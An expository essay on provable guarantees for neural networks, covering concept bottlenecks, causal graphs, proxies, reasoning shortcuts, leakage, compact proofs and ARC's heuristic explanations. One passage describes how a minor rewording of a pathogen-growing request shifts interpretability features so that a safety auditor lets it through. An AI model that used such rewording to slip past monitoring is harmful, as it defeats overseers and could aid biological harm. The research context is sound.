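In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network turns raw data, such as a chest X-ray, into scores for named concepts, and a simpler second stage computes the answer from those scores. Users can see which concepts affect the answer. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic transparency, and uses causal reliability only for models whose structure also matches the causes at work in the world. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer directly from "smoker" and "cough". Users can see this model's structure, but someone who took it for the causal structure would conclude that a cough remedy lowers the risk of cancer. The bank's masks make its network's structure visible in the same sense, but that structure could still be wrong.

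A model's accuracy is a poor test of whether its graph is correct. De Felice's team used software to infer a graph's arrows from synthetic data, then asked a language model to correct the result. For one dataset, whose true graph has 52 arrows, the final graph had 18 mistakes, compared with 74 for the usual bottleneck design, in which every concept points straight at the answer. Yet the two designs had similar accuracy (66.4% and 67.1%), and the team's own model was about as accurate with the learned graph as with the true one.

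Customers' records alone may not be enough for the bank to work out its graph. Suppose sex affects missed payments only through income. Then among customers with the same income, sex is unrelated to missed payments. The same pattern would appear if the arrows ran the other way, from missed payments to income to sex, or if income influenced both of the others. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and nobody can use such records to tell them apart without further assumptions. Here common sense rules out the two alternatives, because income doesn't change anyone's sex. It helps less with a pair like debt and ill health, where either could cause the other.

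If a graph has no loops and no unmeasured common causes, its equivalents all join the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of some arrows. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that a graph can have a great many equivalents when each variable has few connections, which is what they expect in practice. But the bank mainly cares whether an arrow is missing, and it could check that with enough records, provided no influences happen to cancel out.

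This stops working if the records leave out a common cause. Say poor health lowers people's incomes and makes them miss payments, but the bank doesn't record health. If women earn less than men on average, a woman with a given income is likely to be healthier than a man with the same income, because she reached it without his pay advantage. So among customers with equal incomes, women miss fewer payments, even though sex has no direct effect on missed payments. An arrow from sex to missed payments could produce the same pattern, and no test of independence can distinguish the two explanations. Jahn and colleagues prove that once unmeasured common causes are possible, a random graph has on average exponentially many equivalents that join different pairs of variables. Even the correct graph may not be enough. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems with different mechanisms that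 produce identical data and share a graph, including the position of the hidden cause.

Narrowing the choice requires other information. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) lists several options, including the order of events in time and data from different environments. Settling what remains generally takes experiments, according to *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025), but a bank can't run one on income because it can't assign its customers' incomes at random.

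It is cheaper to try to refute a graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that a mild disturbance rarely causes an extreme one. Imagine a company whose graph has an arrow to its payment service from the database and from nothing else. One day the login service fails, and payments slow down by an amount that happens only once in 10,000 times when the database is in its current, ordinary state. If the graph has ten variables besides the login service, the chance that any of them would look this extreme is

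$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10} \approx 0.001,$$

so the engineers can reject the graph after a single event. An arrow from the login service is probably missing. The test needs to know where the trouble started, or at least in how many places it could have started. It also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, and it misses errors that don't make anything look surprising. A graph that survives may still be false.

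If the graph is false, neither studying the bank's network nor proving something else about it would reveal the error, because the masks prevent the weights from representing an influence that the graph omits. The bank could train a second network that includes the omitted arrow and see whether it makes better predictions for new customers. If it does, either the arrow is real or the records are missing a factor such as health.

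### Forbidden information through a proxy

Let $S$ be an entry that the model may not read, coded 0 or 1, and let $Z$ be an allowed entry that equals $S$ for 90% of the people in each group. The model outputs $Z$. Changing $S$ on a form and leaving $Z$ alone never changes the output, so the guarantee holds. But the output is 1 for 90% of the people with $S = 1$ and for 10% of those with $S = 0$.

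The model's output $f(s, z)$ is functionally independent of $S$, which means that $f(0, z) = f(1, z)$ for every $z$. It is not statistically independent of $S$, which would require

$$P(f = 1 \mid S = 1) = P(f = 1 \mid S = 0).$$

Conversely, a model can depend on $S$ in every case and still output 1 equally often for each group. For example, if $Z$ were a fair coin toss unrelated to $S$, a model that output 1 whenever $S$ and $Z$ differed would give a 1 to half of each group.

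Someone can prove functional independence from the masks because it depends only on the model, but statistical independence also depends on the people. In a country where $Z$ matched $S$ only half the time, the model that outputs $Z$ would treat the two groups alike, even with its weights unchanged.

If $Z$ always equalled $S$, the rules "approve if $S$ is 0" and "approve if $Z$ is 0" would approve the same people, but only the first would read $S$. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves more generally that whenever background knowledge allows for a proxy, someone can construct two equivalent decision processes, one of which is formally biased. The paper defines a proxy relative to the background knowledge, and if this doesn't mention the protected entry, nothing counts as a proxy. A checker that used this definition would miss any connection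 that nobody had written down.

Removing strong proxies as well can still leave features that together reveal the protected trait. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but that nobody has a clear way to set thresholds that work for every group. It also separates simple proxies, such as a surname, from complex ones, which are sets of features that reveal the trait only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of a complex proxy. If 15 features each match $S$ 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a list that bans only strong proxies would allow all 15, even though a majority vote among them matches $S$ 95% of the time.

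Removing every clue to an applicant's sex makes the bank's predictions less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Barocas and Selbst's argument that criteria relevant to a decision may also be reliable proxies. Income is the bank's most obvious proxy for sex and probably its best predictor of missed payments.

The direct effect that a missing arrow rules out can even have the opposite sign from the total effect. In an example from *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023), parental income $P$ determines school funding, $F = 2P^3$, and both determine graduates' starting salaries, $F - P^2$ (leaving out random noise).

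Raising $P$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the salary by 0.75 if funding is held at 0.25, but raises it by 1 if funding rises along with $P$. Loftus and colleagues prove that the partial dependence plot, a popular chart for explaining models, shows only the direct effect, so a user who relied on it would overlook a proxy, as happens when the arrow is missing. Their own plots show both effects without examining the model's internals, but they require a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, and that model may be false too.

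The bank could add a second guarantee, such as a limit on the difference between men's and women's approval rates. Checking it requires only the outputs and a record of each customer's sex. Institutions without a record of a protected trait commonly use a prediction of it instead. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this can fail. Suppose customers fall into four equally large types that are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% women. Software predicts "woman" for the first two types and "man" for the others. If the bank approves everyone in the 90% and 40% types and no one else, it approves half of the predicted women and half of the predicted men, but 65% of the actual women and 35% of the actual men.

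Inspecting the network adds little here. It might show that the model relies heavily on postcodes, but someone would still have to know what postcodes reveal about these customers, and the approval rates would show the effect anyway.

### Right answers from misread concepts

Some systems combine a neural network, which reads concepts from a picture, with ordinary software that applies a fixed rule to them. Take pictures of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data contain the right $y$ for each pair of pictures, but not the digits themselves. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 satisfies the rule perfectly, because

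$$(1 - c_1) \text{ XOR } (1 - c_2) = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2.$$

Under some rules, a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 can still get every answer right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. More data of the same kind would not remove it, but a different rule would. If $y$ were the sum of the digits, the inverted network would answer 2 instead of 0 when given two zeros.

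In their driving example, a car must stop whenever it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still stops every time it should. But if someone adds an exception letting the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the car will drive towards a person whom the network has labelled a red light. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would still be valid, but it would not protect that person.

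Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a method for deciding whether a rule fixes what the concepts mean:

1. List the network's concept outputs and the meanings each could have.
2. Write the rule's requirements as constraints on those meanings.
3. Exclude the intended meanings, and have a solver search for any other assignment that satisfies every constraint.

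If the solver finds no other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rule, the rule fixes the meanings. In one of the paper's examples, there are pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rule requires only that the meanings assigned to the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those assigned to the pictures of 1 and 2 do too. Eight assignments fit, even if every picture must have a different meaning. Labeling the picture of 0 correctly leaves two, and labeling the picture of 1 as well leaves only the right one.

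They applied the method to eight standard tasks. The last column shows how many meanings their step-by-step repair procedure had to fix by hand to remove every shortcut, including shortcuts in which two outputs share a meaning.

| Task | Concept outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with no shared meanings | Meanings fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
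| MNIST-EvenOdd (arithmetic) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

Each search took about half a second or less, although the general problem is co-NP-complete, like the network properties that Wurm studied. The repairs are less encouraging, since on BDD-OIA people had to specify the meanings of all 21 concepts themselves and the rule contributed nothing. But Takemura and colleagues used only a few synthetic examples for the logic and driving tasks, and a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

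A result of zero is a further guarantee, obtained without looking inside the network, that any network satisfying the constraints perfectly reads the concepts as intended. But this guarantee is about the rule, and a trained network may satisfy the constraints imperfectly. The zeros for MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math also assume that the network never reads two different digits as the same digit. Without this assumption, a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get every sum in the MNIST-Half constraints right.

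When a rule allows several readings, testing the final answers on the same task can't distinguish them, so somebody has to look at an intermediate value. For XOR, a quick check is enough: show the network a 0 and see which digit it assigns. Marconato and colleagues also suggest training several networks and comparing their readings. Disagreement points to a shortcut, though the networks may also all learn the same one. Labelling the concepts in the training data is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts. None of the remedies researchers have tried on BDD-OIA prevents all of its shortcuts.

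### Extra information in the scores

A network can identify every concept correctly and still include other information in its scores. Suppose the bank uses a bottleneck model with the single concept "stable income", and the network gives a score of 0.90 to men with a stable income and 0.95 to women with one. Both scores round to "yes", so the network's readings are accurate. If the second stage approves only scores between 0.5 and 0.93, it accepts these men and rejects these women. The guarantee still holds, because the decision depends only on the score for "stable income".

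This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept. Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly harm performance (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). One sign of it is accuracy that is too high, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts.

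Low leakage can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on leakage, the extra information that their concepts carry about the answer. Three score between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scores 0.0017. But ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

The model built by De Felice and colleagues also lets the input affect decisions by a route outside its graph. The graph determines which concepts may influence which, but a neural network sets the strength of each influence from each input. When they removed some concepts from a medical dataset, a standard bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while their model's went from 71.4% to 70.8%. The missing information must have come from the rest of the input. In a simulated hiring task, they blocked the only path from "attractive" to "should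 be hired", and the measured effect of the concept fell to zero. But the strengths used in the hiring decision still came from the photograph, so the applicant's looks could in principle affect it.

A simple remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no", as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Nothing else can get through if the rounded readings are always correct, but if some are wrong, the pattern of errors can still carry information. Rounding therefore gives the bank a further guarantee only to the extent that the readings are accurate, and without rounding, someone has to examine the scores.

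Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will be poor at recognising reptiles unless the information reaches it some other way. On this view, leakage can be benign if it makes the model more accurate and people can still improve its answers by correcting its concepts. This is a good argument if the goal is accurate predictions, but it doesn't help a bank that has promised its customers that only the listed concepts affect its decisions.

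### When an assumption lapses

The proof that the two-unit network ignores sex covered only $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, and the result does not hold at $s = 0.5$. If the bank adds "prefer not to say" to its form and codes it as 0.5, some customers' scores will depend on that entry. A line of code that rejects every value except 0 and 1 would prevent this.

Such a check is much harder to write for pictures. De Felice's team trained models to tell odd digits from even ones on images in which all the odd digits were green, and every model failed when tested on images in which the even digits were green. The team's own model had a graph that correctly left out any arrow from colour to parity, but the network that read the images had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the correct digits by hand, the model's accuracy rose to about 90%. Every pixel value in the test images was valid,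 so a range check would have found nothing. Inspecting the network might have exposed its reliance on colour. A test on recoloured digits would have exposed it too, but only if someone had thought to vary the colour.

How engineers enforce a rule also matters on unfamiliar inputs. Marconato's team note that if a rule is enforced only by a penalty during training, the network may break it later, even if the penalty fell to exactly zero. A layer that applies the rule to every answer keeps enforcing it, but only on the concepts the network identifies, which may be wrong.

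A guarantee can also lapse when the bank updates the model, because verification covers only one set of weights. If retraining changes a single weight in the two-unit network, so that its first term becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + 1.01s)$, then at $m = 0.5$ the scores for the two sexes are 2.00 and 2.01. The old proof doesn't apply to the new network, so the bank has to run the verifier again. It also has to do this after storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Retraining doesn't affect the bank's masks.

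Finally, the software may not match the mathematics exactly. Computers usually round each result to about 16 digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001 and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. If the bank rejects every score above 0.6, it would reject the first score but not the second, even though the two sums are equal on paper.

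Even the bank's masks have a gap of this kind. They work because zero times any number is zero. But many programs store a blank field as a special value called "not a number", and zero times that value is again "not a number". If a customer leaves the entry for sex blank and no code handles blanks, the special value passes through the mask and changes output 3, the predicted number of missed payments, to "not a number". Studying the trained weights would not reveal this fault, because they are exactly what the proof assumed. Checking the form for blanks prevents it. To allow for rounding, a proof can replace "identical" with "identical to within a stated tiny amount", as long as the bank's cut-off allows for that amount too.

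## Does proving something about a model require understanding its insides?

If proving a guarantee about a model requires an explanation of how the model works, the guarantee can hardly replace that explanation. Barez and colleagues lean towards this objection, but whether it holds depends on where the guaranteed property comes from.

The missing arrow from sex to missed payments comes from the design of the bank's network. The proof that it is missing multiplies two masks and doesn't use the weights. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the predictions would become worthless, but the entry for sex would still have no direct effect on the third prediction. The proof would still hold, so it can't depend on anything the network learned. A proof that the predictions are usually right has to use the trained weights, because accuracy depends on them.

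Some properties can be either built into a network or learned in training. One is equivariance, which means that a certain change to the input always produces a matching change in the output. For example, shifting a photograph to the left also shifts the outline that a network draws around a face. If engineers build equivariance into a network, it holds exactly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that learned a form of equivariance that their design did not require. It held only approximately, and the researchers had to study the weights to find it.

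But a proof can use a model's weights without anyone understanding them. The verifier proved that the two-unit network ignores sex by working through the cases, using every weight. Understanding the network could shorten that proof but isn't necessary for it, and the same is true of proofs about a small transformer.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, which is one copy of the attention step. On average, they answered 99.92% of sequences correctly. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each transformer over all possible sequences.

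The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences and count the right answers. This requires no understanding and gives the exact accuracy, but it took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. Four numbers was the longest sequence for which this was practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token prompts, so nobody could test them all.

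A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which requires knowing what they have in common. Gross and colleagues analyzed one network and found that its attention head attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 9, 7, 10, the 10 gets about 76% of the attention and the 9 gets 22%. Even if the other three numbers are all 9, the 10 gets 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The other 150 networks worked the same way.

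One of the shorter proofs uses only part of this account. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. Take the sequence 20, 31, 45, 12. If the network correctly answers 45 for every sequence made up of 45, a final 12, and copies of either 20 or 31, it must also answer 45 for this one. So the proof only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ of these, and the proof assumes the worst-case order for each.

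Even shorter proofs don't check combinations of three numbers at all, and they need the full explanation of how the model works. The model's attention to a number rises steadily with the number's size and hardly depends on which number comes last. Such a proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present.

| What the proof goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
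|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about its structure. The first proof treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about $2^{30}$ entries.

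The networks' accuracy is the same in every row, but the guarantees get weaker because each shortcut assumes something worse than what happens. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 points to the right answer's lead when a certain number is small and 1 point when it is large, and another part does the reverse. The lead is always 6, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 2. The averaging trick adds the second part's typical contribution to the first before looking for the worst case. In the experiment, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

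These results support a modest version of the objection. The strongest guarantee came from the proof that used no explanation of the model, but across 102 ways of constructing the proof, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the model. The steps that Gross and colleagues could not shorten involved components they did not understand. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

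In these proofs, the explanation serves only as a hint to the program that computes the guaranteed accuracy. That program has to be correct even if the hint is wrong, so a bad explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. Someone who relies on the result needs to trust the program, just as the user of a certificate needs to trust the checker, but doesn't need to know how the network finds the largest number. The original argument still holds here because it was only about users, although someone else had to explain the network.

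### Larger networks

Wu and Jaburi's team used the same method to judge rival explanations. Their networks combined two rearrangements of five objects into one, a kind of abstract arithmetic that earlier teams had explained in two incompatible ways. Wu and Jaburi's team turned their own explanation into a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations left out too much to give any useful guarantee.

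*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) filled a similar gap in the explanation of networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had explained every part of these networks except the ordinary layer of units in the middle. Those units together approximate an integral, just as a sum of thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

For every new task and network, though, a person had to write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. A general recipe then turns the crosscoder into a proof about the model. The recipe works through the layers and keeps track of how far the description might be from the model's real activity:

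$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can multiply an existing error, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a meaningful bound within a single layer but not for the whole model.

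Gross and colleagues had already run into this problem in a one-layer network. They simplified several of its weight tables, each with only a small error, and had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, so the guarantee was trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not fix the problem, because there would be nothing more to understand.

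### Explanations that need a guarantee

Understanding a model's insides can also depend on proving something about them. Researchers usually explain large language models by examining a simpler network trained to reproduce what one layer computes, using a small number of labelled features at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In their example, a safety auditor reads a request about growing a pathogen and sees features about pathogens. After a minor rewording, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

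One test compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. For one stand-in for GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, equivalent to sharing eight or nine of the 20 features. The other stand-ins tested, including a second one for GPT-2, had overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70. Part of the change in features comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of these small rewordings.

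Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between a stand-in and the layer it imitates across a whole region of that layer's possible inputs. The difference grew in later layers, to the point where, in their view, the features arguably could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Training one stand-in to account for the verifier's bounds cut the proven difference by about 90%, but they could still prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would remain after a rewording. This kind of explanation is a weak basis for a safety guarantee because its accuracy is in doubt until someone proves a bound on it.

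### Rebuilding a model until a proof is possible

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, set out to prove something about a language model the size of GPT-2. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani looked for a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that can do the task when everything else is set to zero, and wanted to prove four properties:

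1. On every prompt in a fixed list, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
2. Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice.
3. Every connection in the circuit is necessary, because removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
4. The choice stays the same after any small change to the list of numbers from which the model computes its final scores.

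Somani first tried to find a circuit that already existed in the trained model. The best small candidate, with 17 connections, got 511 of 512 new prompts right, but a single mistake refutes an exact claim. For the almost identical task of closing a square or curly bracket, the only exact circuit needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

So Somani changed the model. It was already unusual because its attention could give exactly zero weight to a token and its units computed functions made of straight-line pieces. Somani first removed all 25 steps that rescale the numbers between layers, which made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. In the attention heads that seemed to matter, Somani then replaced the learned rule for choosing what to attend to with short programs that depend only on which tokens are present and their positions. Finally, Somani retrained only the parts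 of those heads that pass information on.

The circuit that resulted has three connections. They run from the input to the first layer's ordinary units, from there to one of the programmed heads, and from that head to the scores for the two marks. Somani proved all four properties for 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. The fourth property has a simple formula. If $m$ is the lead of the right mark's score over the wrong one's, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights that produce the two scores, the choice can't change as long as no entry in the list moves by as much as

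$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}.$$

For example, if the lead is 0.6 and the weights differ by 2 and −1, this radius is $0.6/3 = 0.2$. Somani required a radius of more than 0.01, and the smallest among the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

The claim is very narrow. It covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which it fails. It concerns only the choice between two quotation marks, so the model might still prefer some other token to both. It also does not cover how the original model closed quotations. Even the rebuilt model usually chose correctly without the circuit, getting 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with the programmed heads switched off. Somani acknowledges that anyone could confirm the first property by running the circuit on the whole list. The proof is most useful for the fourth property, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

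Somani needed some understanding of the model to decide which parts to replace, but it was the replacement that made the proof possible. By the end, part of what the model had learned was written as a short, readable program.

### Giving up on proof

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on finding the largest number. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC concludes from that work that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that play no real role. Excluding those would require proving that a pattern is absent, which is notoriously difficult. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though everyone expects it.

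ARC proposes to reason about networks the way mathematicians reason informally about π. In a heuristic explanation, you assume there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and make your best guess on that basis. No one knows of a pattern in the digits of π, so the best guess is that one tenth of them are zeros. If someone found a pattern, the guess would change. When ARC applied this approach to a network that finds the largest number in its input, the estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

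ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding two amounts of surprise: how many arbitrary-looking facts the explanation contains, and how surprising the behaviour remains once you accept the explanation. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

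1. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106.25$ bits, for a total of 107.25.
3. The NOT gates in the top and bottom halves follow a matching pattern. This costs another 15 bits, and the total falls only slightly, to 107.17.
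4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits and completes the explanation. The bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and "X or not X" is always true. The total is 23 bits, with no surprise left.

The final explanation is also a proof, but the second only gives a reason to be less surprised. ARC expects the best available explanation for large networks to often be of the second kind.

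According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because its purpose is to let an algorithm predict the network's behaviour. Suppose that a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and that the explanation shows they are independent. The algorithm can then estimate the three probabilities from about three million test runs and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Finding the same answer by running the network until a disaster occurred would take around $10^{18}$ runs.

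ARC's most concrete result is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any inputs. Their algorithm calculates how the values in each layer are distributed, starting with averages and correlations and then adding finer corrections. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage over sampling was even larger for rare events. Testing $N$ random inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability well below $1/N$, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors under 30% for some events 100 times less likely than $1/N$, using a similar amount of computation.

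However, the method relies on the weights being random, and training creates the kind of structure it ignores. A researcher at ARC wrote in an overview of its work that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which such structure matters. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, partly because a failure would have a significant chance of becoming apparent within 6 to 12 months.

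Even complete success would not produce guarantees in the original argument's sense. The three conditions for a disaster might be connected in a way that nobody had pointed out, and then the estimate of $10^{-18}$ would be far too low. A bank could accept such an estimate for many purposes, but it would have to trust that the search for hidden structure had been thorough.

### Guaranteeing that a model can be read

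Engineers can also use a guarantee to provide an explanation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Just before it chooses a word, the model passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts. The state is a sum of parts, and the score for each word is a weighted sum of the state's entries, so the score splits exactly into one contribution from each part. For example, a score of 2.2 for the word "approve" might consist of 2.0 from "stable income", 0.5 from "long-standing customer" and −0.3 from an unnamed remainder.

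The split would be just as exact with random weights, so it is a property of the design. The design does not determine what the concepts mean. Madsen and colleagues extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to recognise them, but it may still identify some of them wrongly, like the network that mistook every 0 for a 1. The remainder can contain any information. The split also doesn't show how the rest of the network arrived at "stable income".

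The concept layer appears to make predictions only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow with size across models whose training compute varied about a thousandfold. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also found that larger models recognised the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder, though they chose these measures themselves.

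In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that a single readable layer is not enough, because it can't show which earlier step caused a bad output. Yang wants several readable points along the way, where people can inspect and change the contents before the system acts. For example, a customer-service system would pause at the refund amount. Yang thinks making everything readable would go too far, because networks let concepts overlap so that they can store many more concepts than they have units. So far, systems with such checkpoints mostly work on one narrow task each, and nobody has a general vocabulary of symbols that could match the range of a language model.

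### Which guarantees stand on their own

A guarantee is independent of what a network learned if its proof holds for any weights. This is true of the guarantees provided by masks, grammars, and layers that correct an output, and of the exact split of Steerling's scores. Certificates for single answers are also independent, because they can be checked without examining the network.

Guarantees about learned behaviour are independent of human understanding only when a computer can feasibly work through the cases, as it can for four small numbers or for the controllers that verifiers handle today. For larger systems, somebody has to find out what the cases have in common, or write a program that does. Nobody has done this for the general behaviour of a trained language model, so the objection still applies to those models.

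Designers can sometimes prove that a network has a property without understanding its weights by building that property into the design, as they do with networks that are monotone by construction. They can't guarantee accuracy this way, because it depends on what the network learns.

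## Is a reliable system enough, or are people owed reasons?

Even without a guarantee of accuracy, the bank can test its network on past customers. Some philosophers think that if the predictions are usually right, the bank may rely on the network without knowing how it works. Others reply that nobody can judge reliability from the outside, or that institutions owe people reasons however reliable their systems are. If either reply is right, premise 4 fails in many cases, because an explanation would give the user something they need that no proof supplies.

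### Relying on what nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, started from computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They argued that scientists may still believe the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and called this view computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. ("True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand.)

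Durán describes three types of reliability indicator, which provide evidence that an algorithm is reliable: technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny. One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Its search method had worked well before, which is evidence of technical performance. It linked diseases, genes and drugs in ways that biologists accept, which is evidence of sound scientific practice. Social scrutiny came from a later debate, in which other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses and its proponents largely accepted this. Further laboratory tests supported the proposal.

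A formal guarantee belongs mainly with technical performance, where Durán lists formal verification among the marks of successful practice. But it also draws on the other types, because lenders use their knowledge of borrowers to propose the specification, for instance that a higher income should never lower a credit score, and other people have to agree that this is the right requirement.

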